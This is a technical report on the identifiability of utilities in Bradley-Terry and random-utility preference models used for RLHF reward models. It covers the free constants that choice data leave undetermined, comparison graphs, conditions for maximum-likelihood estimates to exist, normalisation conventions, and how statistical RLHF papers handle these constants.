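# Identifiability of utilities in Bradley-Terry and random-utility preference models used for RLHF

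## Reward models, random utility and what it means to identify a utility

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Annotators read two answers to the same request and pick the one they like better. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that assigns a number to any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with high numbers. Psychologists and economists inferred such numbers from choices long before language models existed, and economists call them utilities.

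Choice data never determine a utility completely. Adding ten to the utility of every answer leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two sets of utilities. This ambiguity looks harmless, but others may not be, since the reward model's scores influence what the language model does. Statisticians and econometricians study such ambiguities under the name of identification.

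### From human choices to a trained policy

Textbooks count the stages of RLHF differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has three and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has four, because the second book makes the gathering of preferences a stage of its own. The procedure is the same. It starts with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers, and then:

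1. The fine-tuned model generates two responses to each of many prompts $x$.
2. An annotator picks one response of each pair. The record consists of the prompt, the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$.
3. Developers fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, so that chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones.
4. They train the language model against the fitted reward, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started.

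For step 3, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives the usual loss:

$$\min_\phi\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability, and the loss is small when the fitted model assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt.

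Step 4 treats the language model as a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each response given the prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model that the pipeline starts with. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. OpenAI used this pipeline to train its 2022 InstructGPT models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that in production, developers run the pipeline repeatedly, with new comparisons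 and refitted reward models.

The same book notes that a pairwise comparison may hide how intense a preference is. An annotator who finds answer A slightly better than B and one who finds it vastly better both tick A, so their answers give only ordinal information, a ranking. But the objective in step 4 trades reward against a penalty, so it also depends on the sizes of the gaps in reward, which are cardinal information. The reward model gets these sizes from how often people choose each answer, using a theory of why their choices vary.

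### Random utility and the Bradley-Terry formula

In a random utility model each option $i$ has a fixed utility $u_i$ and a random part $\varepsilon_i$, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total $u_i + \varepsilon_i$. For two options,

$$P(i \succ j) = P(\varepsilon_j - \varepsilon_i < u_i - u_j) = F(u_i - u_j),$$

where $i \succ j$ means that the chooser picks $i$ over $j$. The link function $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the difference in noise, which the simple versions of the model take to be the same for every pair. Choosing $F = \sigma$ gives the Bradley-Terry model:

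$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}} = \frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}, \qquad w_i = e^{u_i}.$$

The positive number $w_i$ is the option's strength. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. In RLHF the options are two responses to one prompt, and $u_i$ becomes $r(x,y_i)$. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that moving from a list of options to a function lets one shared $r$ predict choices between responses that nobody has compared.

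The idea of noisy comparison comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He attributed this to an inner reaction that fluctuates around a typical value, and he assumed the fluctuations were normally distributed. He called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct" and set its origin and unit by convention.

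The strength formula comes from chess. Ernst Zermelo wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others (his paper is cited as 1928 or 1929). According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula. He noticed that multiplying all strengths by the same factor changes no winning probability, so he fixed their sum. In his example, the New York tournament of 1924, he set it to 100.

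Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, and it is named after them. They recommended comparing options using the logarithms of the strengths, which are the utilities above. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces the passage. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the strength formula from an axiom, roughly that the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available.

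Daniel McFadden brought the approach into economics with a 1974 paper that became the standard reference for the version with many options. He was studying travel, where people go by car or by bus, never by a mixture of the two that responds smoothly to prices. As he recalled in Access Magazine, he reasoned that when tastes vary across a population, self-interest leads some people to one option and others to another, so choice probabilities depend predictably on the options' characteristics.

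*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the model, which uses a logistic curve where Thurstone's uses a normal one. One derivation, due to Thompson and Singh in 1967, treats a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, its distribution approaches the normal and Thurstone's model follows. If it is their maximum, the limit for many common kinds of stimulus is the Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer right tail, and the difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal spread is logistic. The two fitted models are usually very similar in practice, so the choice between them makes little difference to predictions, but a good fit also gives little evidence about which account of the psychology is right.

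Thurstone and McFadden also attributed the randomness to different sources. Thurstone's basic case was one observer whose judgments vary, while McFadden's was a population whose members may each be perfectly consistent. Preference data for RLHF can contain both kinds of variation, and the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) at times gives each annotator their own unobserved reward function. The loss above uses a single $r$ and does not distinguish between the two kinds of variation.

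### What unlimited data would settle

Identification is a question about an imaginary situation in which the data never run out. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, puts it roughly so: if the whole population behind the data were known, would the quantity of interest be known too? For preference data, the population is the true probability of each choice between each pair that people compare. Write $P$ for all of these probabilities together, and $P_u$ for the ones that the model predicts from a utility $u$. The utilities that fit perfectly are then

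$$\mathcal{I}(P) = \{u : P_u = P\}.$$

If exactly one utility fits the data, the data identify it. If several fit, the utility is only partially identifiable. Often it is identified up to a transformation, meaning that the set of fitting utilities consists of one utility and every utility obtained from it by a change in some family $T$, such as adding a constant. A normalisation picks a single member of this set by convention. Zermelo did this for strengths by fixing their sum. Fang and colleagues list the two usual conventions for utilities, which are to make them sum to zero or to set one option's utility to zero.

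Thurstone did a rough version of this analysis in 1927 by counting equations and unknowns. In the most general form of his law, the size of the fluctuations differs between specimens, and the fluctuations within each pair have their own correlation. He saw that each new pair then adds an unknown as well as an equation, so the unknowns always outnumber the equations. Assuming one common correlation makes the problem soluble, by his count, with five or more specimens, since five give ten equations for nine unknowns. Counting is a crude test because equations can be redundant, but he had seen that the general problem needs an assumption that more judgements cannot replace.

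More data reduces estimation error but does not make an unidentified utility identifiable. Suppose annotators compare two responses 100 times and choose the first one 73 times. The Bradley-Terry estimate of the utility gap is about 1.0, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. With 10,000 comparisons and the same proportion, the interval shrinks to about 0.95 to 1.04. But utilities of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101 and 100, however many comparisons are collected. This illustrates Lewbel's point that identification comes logically before estimation, since no estimator can converge to the true value of a parameter that is not identified.

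Misspecification is a different problem, in which the model is wrong about how people choose. Four responses form six pairs and so have six choice probabilities, but a Bradley-Terry model has only three free utility gaps to match them. Even with three responses, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 90%, no utilities reproduce those probabilities and $\mathcal{I}(P)$ is empty. Fitting the model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair still gives all three responses the same utility and predicts a 50% probability for every choice.

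A wrong model can also fit well, which makes the error harder to notice. In 1973, McFadden's team forecast that the new BART railway around San Francisco would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But McFadden wrote that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would still take the bus. Accurate predictions of choices are therefore weaker evidence about the underlying utilities than about the choices themselves.

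### Reporting the whole set

The economist Charles Manski has argued since the late 1980s that when several values are compatible with the data, researchers should report the whole set, rather than follow the common practice of adding assumptions until one remains. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes first finding the values compatible with the data alone, then adding assumptions step by step and showing how each one shrinks the set. The goal is to show how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions, whether or not a single value remains at the end.

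A poll illustrates how the same data can support different conclusions under different assumptions. Of 1,000 people asked a yes-or-no question, 800 answer, and 480 of those say yes. Without any assumption about the 200 who didn't answer, the share of yes among all 1,000 is between 48% and 68%. If we assume they are no more likely to say yes than those who answered, the share is between 48% and 60%. If we assume they are equally likely to say yes, the share is exactly 60%.

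With preference data, the same procedure would start with choice frequencies and no assumptions about noise. It would then add, in order, a link function that rises with the utility gap, the function's logistic shape, and a single utility for all annotators. RLHF as practised makes all of these assumptions from the start. Molinari quotes a 1950 warning against doing so by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl, who told econometricians to resist the temptation to choose a model because it makes the interesting quantities identifiable. There is at least reason to suspect that the logistic curve was chosen this way, since it is often used for convenience.

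### Whole responses and sequences of steps

So far the object of choice has been a whole response to a prompt. This is the one-step setting: the policy sees $x$, produces $y$, and the episode is over. A great deal of theory about RLHF concerns a setting with many steps instead, which reinforcement learning took over from the mathematics of control. At each time $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, possibly at random. A policy is now a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ for choosing actions in states. The sequence $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it,

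$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$, at most one, that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.81 to the return.

When an annotator compares two clips of a simulated robot, the items compared are trajectories, and the Bradley-Terry model becomes $P(\xi \succ \xi') = \sigma(G(\xi) - G(\xi'))$, with the return $G$ as the utility. Identification gets harder because training needs the reward of each step, while the annotator judges only the total. A clip that earns 1 and then 0 has the same undiscounted return as one that earns 0 and then 1, so the choices don't reveal which step earned the reward unless other clips separate the two steps. Joar Skalse and colleagues have worked out in detail which reward functions remain possible given comparisons of this kind.

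Text generation fits either description. In the many-step version, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. In practice, training combines the two. The reward model scores whole responses, while the standard training algorithm, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes it, includes the KL penalty in the reward for each step.

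### Three literatures on one problem

Over the past few years, researchers worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals have proved a series of results about what can and cannot be learned about a reward from preference data. It is fair to ask whether these results added anything to choice theory, where similar questions had been studied for decades, including cases where the data do not determine a single answer. Molinari lists Block and Marschak (1960), Falmagne (1978), and McFadden and Richter (1991) among the forerunners of partial identification, because they bounded the distributions of preferences that could produce random choices.

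This report therefore assesses the alignment-motivated papers, those whose stated motivation is aligning AI systems with human intentions, against choice theory and the related econometrics and psychometrics. Between the two is a statistical literature on RLHF, in which researchers adopt the Bradley-Terry model and mostly study how many comparisons are needed for a good reward estimate or a good policy. They have to deal with the constants that choices leave undetermined before they can state a theorem, whereas alignment-motivated researchers usually study what choices leave undetermined as their main subject.

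## Why choices reveal only utility differences, and only among linked items

The Bradley-Terry formula turns utilities into choice probabilities. Solving it for the utilities shows how much the probabilities reveal. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that people choose $i$ over $j$. The odds of that choice are $p_{ij}/p_{ji}$, and their logarithm is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} = u_i - u_j.$$

Each choice probability gives one difference in utility. If people choose answer A over answer B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is $\log 3$, about 1.10. Adding the same constant to both utilities leaves this difference unchanged.

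If people compare every pair, the data determine the utilities up to this constant. Suppose two sets of utilities, $u$ and $v$, predict the same probability for every pair. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities require equal differences, $u_i - u_j = v_i - v_j$. Rearranging gives $u_i - v_i = u_j - v_j$, so $u$ and $v$ differ by the same amount for every item. The same result holds whenever the choice probability is a known, continuous and strictly increasing function of the utility difference (Yellott, 1977, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*). Thurstone's normal model therefore has the same free constant.

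### The logistic curve and its unit

The logistic curve follows from a particular kind of noise. A standard Gumbel variable falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Give options $i$ and $j$ independent noise of this kind and write $w_i = e^{u_i}$ for the strength of $i$, as before. The total $u_i + \varepsilon_i$ then falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-w_i e^{-x})$. To find how often $i$ wins, take each value $x$ that its total can have, multiply the density there by the probability that the total of $j$ is lower, and integrate:

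$$P(i \succ j) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w_i e^{-x} e^{-w_i e^{-x}} \cdot e^{-w_j e^{-x}}\, dx = \int_0^\infty w_i\, e^{-(w_i+w_j)t}\, dt = \frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}.$$

The second step substitutes $t = e^{-x}$. Yellott credits Eric Holman and Anthony Marley with the result, which extends to choices among any number of options.

The noise need not be fully independent. A random quantity added to the totals of both options cancels just as a constant does, whatever its distribution. An annotator who feels generous and likes every answer more by the same amount will still make the same choices. We also cannot infer from pairwise choices that the noise is Gumbel, because Yellott proved that other distributions also have logistic differences.

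The variance of a standard Gumbel variable is $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64, but nothing in the choices requires this value. If the noise is $s$ times as large, the model becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{s}\right),$$

and a 75% preference means a gap of 1.10 when $s=1$ and 2.20 when $s=2$. As Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, put it, multiplying the utilities and the noise scale by the same positive number leaves the distribution of responses unchanged. They therefore fix the scale instead of estimating it. Asking people to choose from larger sets would not help. Yellott proved that two noise distributions of the same shape, with different means and variances, fit exactly the same choice probabilities for sets of every size.

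A Bradley-Terry utility is measured in units of noise. The difference between two standard Gumbel variables has a standard deviation of about 1.81, so a utility gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation. The Elo scale in chess uses a different unit for the same model, with 400 points representing odds of 10 to 1 and 191 points representing odds of 3 to 1. The unit matters when comparing two fitted models. If the gaps fitted to one team of annotators are twice as large as those fitted to another, the first team may have stronger preferences or may just be more consistent.

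### Luce's ratio scale

Luce reached the same constant without mentioning noise. Let $p_T(i)$ be the probability of choosing $i$ from a full set of options $T$, and $p_S(i)$ the probability of choosing it from a smaller set $S$. His axiom is

$$p_S(i) = \frac{p_T(i)}{\sum_{k\in S} p_T(k)}.$$

Removing options therefore doesn't change the odds between the others. If we set $w_i = \kappa\, p_T(i)$ for any positive $\kappa$, the axiom becomes $p_S(i) = w_i / \sum_{k \in S} w_k$, and $\kappa$ cancels. Hamilton and colleagues give a short proof that no other strengths fit. Applying the formula to the full set $T$ shows that any strengths that fit must be proportional to the probabilities $p_T(i)$.

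Strength is therefore measured on a ratio scale, like weight. Switching from pounds to kilograms doesn't change how many times heavier one thing is than another. Taking logarithms turns the free factor $\kappa$ into a free additive constant, since $\log(\kappa w_i) = \log\kappa + \log w_i$.

Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 3 to 2, so the strengths of A, B and C are in the proportions 9 : 3 : 2. The model then predicts that people choose A over C with probability 9/11, about 82%, even if nobody has compared them. Adding the utility differences gives the same result. They are 1.10 and 0.41, their sum is about 1.50, and $\sigma(1.50)$ is about 82%.

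On this scale, it is meaningful to say that A is three times as strong as B, but not that A has twice the utility of B. With strengths 9 and 3, the utilities are 2.20 and 1.10, so A has twice the utility of B. If we halve all the strengths, the utilities become 1.50 and 0.41, which raises the ratio to 3.7 but leaves the gap at 1.10.

### Testing the model around a triangle

Although the level of the utilities is free, the data can still contradict the model. The three log-odds among A, B and C are differences between the same three utilities, so they must sum to zero around the triangle. In terms of odds,

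$$\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} \times \frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} \times \frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 1.$$

In the example, $3 \times \tfrac{3}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{9} = 1$. If people chose A over C only 70% of the time, the product would be 1.93, so no utilities could reproduce all three probabilities. For the 90% preference cycle described earlier, the product is $9^3 = 729$.

Hamilton and colleagues trace the rule to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955 and derived the Bradley-Terry model from it. If we choose any item as a reference and define every other item's utility as its log-odds against that reference, the rule makes the log-odds between any two other items equal to the difference of their utilities. So the model holds exactly if all choice probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and every triangle satisfies the rule. Luce and Patrick Suppes later used an equivalent form, the product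 rule $p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} = p_{AC}\,p_{CB}\,p_{BA}$, under which the two possible circular results are equally likely. In the example, each has a probability of 8.2%.

Thomas Jech defended the rule in 1983 using indirect comparisons, in which A and C each face B. He counted a win for A over C if A beats B and B beats C, a win for C over A if both results go the other way, and nothing otherwise. With the probabilities above, A wins 45% of the time and C 10%, which gives odds of 9 to 2, exactly as the model predicts. Jech concluded that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find a little bold.

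The rule would fail for some answers. Suppose C is a copy of A with a spelling mistake, and B is written in a completely different style. People might split evenly between A and B, and almost evenly between B and C, yet nearly always choose A over C. The spelling mistake decides the choice only when everything else is equal, and a single utility for each answer cannot represent that.

The number of such checks grows quickly with the number of items. Fang and colleagues count $n(n-1)/2$ choice probabilities among $n$ items but only $n-1$ free parameters, so ten items give 36 independent restrictions to check. If people compare only some of the pairs, restrictions come only from closed loops of comparisons. A chain from A to B to C has no loop, so the model fits it perfectly whatever the probabilities are. Real datasets seldom contain all choice sets or all pairs, so *A Characterization of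 the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) extends the classical conditions to data from any collection of choice sets.

In practice the test also needs good estimates of the probabilities. Li and Xu caution that choice frequencies are not reliable estimates unless people have judged the same pair repeatedly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard RLHF has to infer preference strength by generalising across comparisons. Even many judgements may not be enough to distinguish between similar models. From the same 75% and 60%, Thurstone's normal model predicts that A beats C 82.3% of the time, against 81.8% for Bradley-Terry. Detecting that difference would take more than 20,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly.

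### Items that no chain of comparisons joins

The prediction for A against C relied on B, which people had compared with both. In a comparison graph, the nodes are items, and an edge joins two items if people have compared them. A connected component is a set of items that chains of edges join to one another but to nothing outside the set. Within a component, adding the log-odds along a chain gives the utility difference between any two items. No chain joins items in different components, so the data don't determine the difference between their utilities. If all the utilities in one component rise by 10, every probability in the data stays the same. With $K$ components, even unlimited data on the same pairs leave $K$ free constants, one for each component.

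Fang and colleagues note that much of the literature assumes identifiability without defining it, and they define it relative to the comparison graph. If the graph is connected, one linear constraint $\sum_i b_i u_i = 0$ makes the utilities unique, provided that the weights $b_i$ do not sum to zero. Adding $c$ to every utility changes the left side by $c\sum_i b_i$, so a constraint whose weights sum to zero cannot fix the level. For example, $u_A - u_B = 0$ is a claim that people are indifferent between A and B, not a convention for setting the level.

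Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time and C over D 60% of the time, but never compare answers across the two pairs. The utilities of A, B, C and D could then be 1.10, 0, 0.41 and 0, or equally 1.10, 0, 100.41 and 100. With the first set, the model predicts that A beats C about two times in three, and with the second, that A practically never does. Making all four utilities sum to zero removes only one of the two arbitrary constants. Making each pair sum to zero removes both and gives 0.55, −0.55, 0.20 and −0.20, but A ranks above C and B below D only because of that convention. A well-estimated probability of choosing B over C would let the data determine how the two pairs compare.

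Assumptions about the items can also link the pairs. Li and Xu consider utilities that are weighted sums of known features, with the same weights for all items. Their example has two yes-or-no features. Suppose A has both features, B has neither, C has only the first and D has only the second. Comparing A with B then gives the sum of the two weights, 1.10, and comparing C with D gives their difference, 0.41. The weights must be about 0.75 and 0.35, so the model predicts that A beats C 59% of the time, although no comparison links the pairs.

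Li and Xu's general condition, stated in terms of the rank of a matrix, is that every permitted change in the weights must alter the utility difference between at least two items in the same component. Otherwise the change would not show up in the data. The inference in the example also assumes that the features do not interact. If an answer with both features gets a bonus of unknown size, comparing A with B gives the sum of the weights plus the bonus, and we can no longer predict how A compares with C.

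### When a finite dataset has no finite estimate

With unlimited data, connected comparisons are enough to identify utility differences, but a finite dataset may still not give a finite estimate. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, the likelihood of a utility gap $d$ is $\sigma(d)^{10}$, which is 0.62 at $d=3$, 0.94 at $d=5$ and 0.9995 at $d=10$. The likelihood keeps rising as $d$ grows, so no finite estimate exists.

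A unique, finite estimate of the items' strengths exists if and only if, however we divide the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Lester Ford described this condition in 1957, and Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, restates the two ways it can fail. If the two groups are never compared, there is no basis for rating one against the other. If one group wins every comparison between them, doubling the strengths of its items always raises the likelihood. According to Hunter, Zermelo had proved a similar result in 1929.

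We can check Ford's condition with a graph of wins, in which an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. A pair need not have results in both directions. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, the arrows form a circle and the estimate exists, with three equal utilities. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the same pairs have been compared, but no finite estimate exists.

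*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* connects the existence of a unique finite estimate to an older result on logistic regression. If the items can be given scores, not all equal, so that no winner scores lower than the item it beat, then moving the utilities in the direction of those scores never lowers the likelihood, and there is no unique finite estimate. If only equal scores meet this condition, the estimate exists, and the paper calls this case overlap.

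A developer can inspect the comparison graph before collecting any judgements, but, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, Ford's condition can be checked only afterwards. Finite utilities make every choice probability lie strictly between 0 and 1, so with enough repetitions each compared pair will almost certainly produce wins in both directions. A connected comparison graph then yields a strongly connected graph of wins, which satisfies Ford's condition.

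Adding a penalty on large utilities always gives a finite estimate, but we may learn little from it about people's preferences. Li and Xu observe that when the data put no limit on some direction, the strength of the penalty largely determines the estimate in that direction. If we subtract $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}d^2$ from the log-likelihood in the earlier example of ten straight wins, the estimated gap is 1.6 with $\lambda = 1$, 3.4 with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 5.2 with $\lambda = 0.01$. The predicted chance that A wins rises from 84% to 97% to 99.5%, although the data are the same.

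This is common in preference data for language models. If a prompt has two responses and one judgement, its graph of wins is a single arrow, which is never strongly connected. If the two responses had separate, unpenalised utilities, fitting them would widen the gap between them without limit. Any finite gap has to come from what the reward model has learned on other prompts, from penalties, or from stopping training.

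### One free constant for every prompt

In reward modelling each item is a prompt with one response, and annotators never compare across prompts. Two prompts are therefore always in different components, and the rewards

$$r(x,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

predict exactly the same choices for any function $c$ of the prompt. This follows from the reward-model formula that Fang and colleagues give, where $c(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. With 100,000 prompts and two responses to each, there are 200,000 rewards to learn, and the comparisons determine at most 100,000 differences. The other 100,000 degrees of freedom are the constants. A prompt can also have more than one. If it has four responses and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, that prompt alone has two free constants.

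A reward model gives a number for every prompt and response, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how those numbers compare across prompts. Scoring every prompt with the same network usually doesn't fix this, even though shared features linked the two pairs above. Any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length or topic, has the same value for both responses and cancels. A network that reads the prompt can usually represent many functions $c(x)$, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer one of them. The one it learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure.

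When comparisons are only between answers to the same prompt, they provide no evidence that an answer about tax law with a reward of 5 is better than a limerick with a reward of −3. They also don't justify applying one reward threshold to all prompts, for instance by discarding every answer with a reward below zero. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function $c(x)$ of the prompt.

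Comparing responses across prompts could determine the constants up to one shared constant. Linking 1,000 prompts takes at least 999 such comparisons, each repeated often enough to estimate a probability. But annotators would have to decide, for example, whether they prefer an answer about tax law to a limerick, and it isn't obvious what that question means when the two respond to different prompts.

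### Choosing where zero lies

If the graph is connected, a normalisation removes the remaining constant. The table shows four ways to do this for A, B and C. The last also needs data on how people compare the answers with getting no answer at all, and the example assumes that they prefer C to no answer 25% of the time.

| Convention | A | B | C | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities sum to zero | 0.87 | −0.23 | −0.64 | The average utility of the three |
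| C is the reference item | 1.50 | 0.41 | 0 | As good as C |
| Strengths sum to one | −0.44 | −1.54 | −1.95 | As strong as all three together |
| No answer is the outside option | 0.41 | −0.69 | −1.10 | As good as no answer |

The gaps are the same in every row, so all four conventions lead to the same predictions about A, B and C. However, the uncertainty reported for the individual utilities depends on the convention. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) proved in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that making the utilities sum to zero minimizes the total variance of the estimated utilities, and they recommend it for that reason.

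Wu and colleagues give the example of a survey from March 2020, in which 52 members of a statistics department made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. The software they used takes the first item in the dataset as the reference and fixes its utility at zero. That item was "Virtual Meeting", which appeared in only eight comparisons, and all the other activities had very wide confidence intervals. When Wu and colleagues instead made the utilities sum to zero, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others had fairly narrow ones. The uncertainty about the difference between any two activities is the same under both conventions. The wide intervals mislead only readers who compare them by eye instead of calculating an interval for the difference.

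The drawback of making the utilities sum to zero is that each utility then depends on which other items are in the set. Adding a terrible fourth answer lowers the average, so the utilities of A, B and C must all rise to bring the sum back to zero, even though nobody's opinion of them has changed. Fixing the utility of a reference item instead avoids this, as long as that item stays in the set.

Economists often include an outside option, such as buying nothing, and set its utility to zero. The zero is still a convention, but including the option adds information, which the other conventions do not. The sign of every other utility now shows whether that item is better or worse than the outside option. In the table, A is better than no answer and B and C are worse, which cannot be learned from comparisons among A, B and C alone.

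Adding "no answer" as an outside option for every prompt does not solve the problem of separate prompts. Setting its utility to zero is harmless for one prompt, but doing so for 1,000 prompts adds 999 assumptions, which together mean that going without an answer is equally bad every time. That is hard to believe if one user asks what to do about an overdose and another asks for a limerick, and choices within each prompt cannot show whether it is true.

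## How statistical papers on RLHF handle the undetermined constants

Proving how many comparisons RLHF needs requires measuring how far the fitted reward is from the true one. Because the reward has a free constant for every prompt, that distance is not well defined until one specifies which differences between two rewards count as errors. The statistical papers that took up RLHF in 2023 mostly do this in a line or two, by constraining the reward's parameters or by subtracting the reward of some reference. In at least one paper, this step achieves less than the paper claims, but the main theorem still holds.

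### A constraint that removes one constant

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, set out to give the pipeline behind InstructGPT a statistical theory. They assume that the reward is linear,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and the response, and $\theta$ is a list of unknown weights. In a language model, these features usually come from the network with its last layer removed. The paper fixes the unit in a footnote, by setting the noise scale to one. For the level, it assumes that the true weights $\theta^*$ sum to zero and have length at most $B$, "to ensure the identifiability" of $\theta^*$.

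The constraint works for a single prompt when each response has its own indicator feature, equal to one for that response and zero for all others. The weights are then the utilities, and the constraint is the usual sum-to-zero normalisation, which is enough to identify them if comparisons link all the responses. Shah and colleagues analysed this case in 2015, and the constraint probably comes from their work.

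Two prompts are enough to break it. Take the two unlinked pairs from the previous section, A with B and C with D, and let each pair answer its own prompt, with one indicator feature per response. Two directions of change are then undetectable:

$$(1,1,0,0) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,0,1,1).$$

The constraint rules out their sum, $(1,1,1,1)$, but not their difference, $(1,1,-1,-1)$. The weights (0.55, −0.55, 0.20, −0.20) and (1.05, −0.05, −0.30, −0.70) both sum to zero and predict the same choices, but C is better than B under the first set and worse under the second. The limit on length doesn't help much either. With $B = 2$, we can still raise the first two weights in the first set and lower the last two by the same amount, up to 0.91. In the earlier example with 100,000 prompts, the constraint removes one free constant and leaves 99,999.

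With other features, the constraint can give the wrong rewards. In Li and Xu's example from the previous section, A has two features, B has neither, and the comparisons determine the weights as about 0.75 and 0.35. Requiring the weights to sum to zero would give A and B equal rewards, even though 75% of people choose A. A linear constraint is a harmless convention only if the undetectable changes form a single line and the constraint rules out every nonzero change along it. If there are no undetectable changes, the constraint is a substantive claim about what people like. If there are two or more independent ones, a single constraint is not enough to determine the weights.

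Zhu and colleagues partly allow for this. They note that one version of their bound holds only if the comparisons fully determine the weights or a constraint excludes every undetectable direction, and they give another version for all other cases. RLHF with many prompts falls under the second version, at least with indicator features.

### Counting only the errors that comparisons can detect

The more important device is the way they measure error. Write $z_i$ for the difference between the two feature lists in comparison $i$, and define

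$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top, \qquad \|\Delta\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma\, \Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (\Delta^\top z_i)^2}.$$

If $\Delta$ is the error in the weights, then $\Delta^\top z_i$ is the error in the reward gap of comparison $i$. So $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ is the typical error in the reward gaps between responses that people compared. It is a semi-norm rather than a norm because it can be zero when $\Delta$ is nonzero. In the two-prompt example, it is zero for every undetectable change, including the one that the constraint misses.

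The theorem bounds the error of the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that the analyst chooses. Adding $\lambda I$ gives the undetectable directions a little weight, and the term $\lambda B^2$ pays for it: in those directions the bound relies only on the assumption that the weights have length at most $B$. If $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

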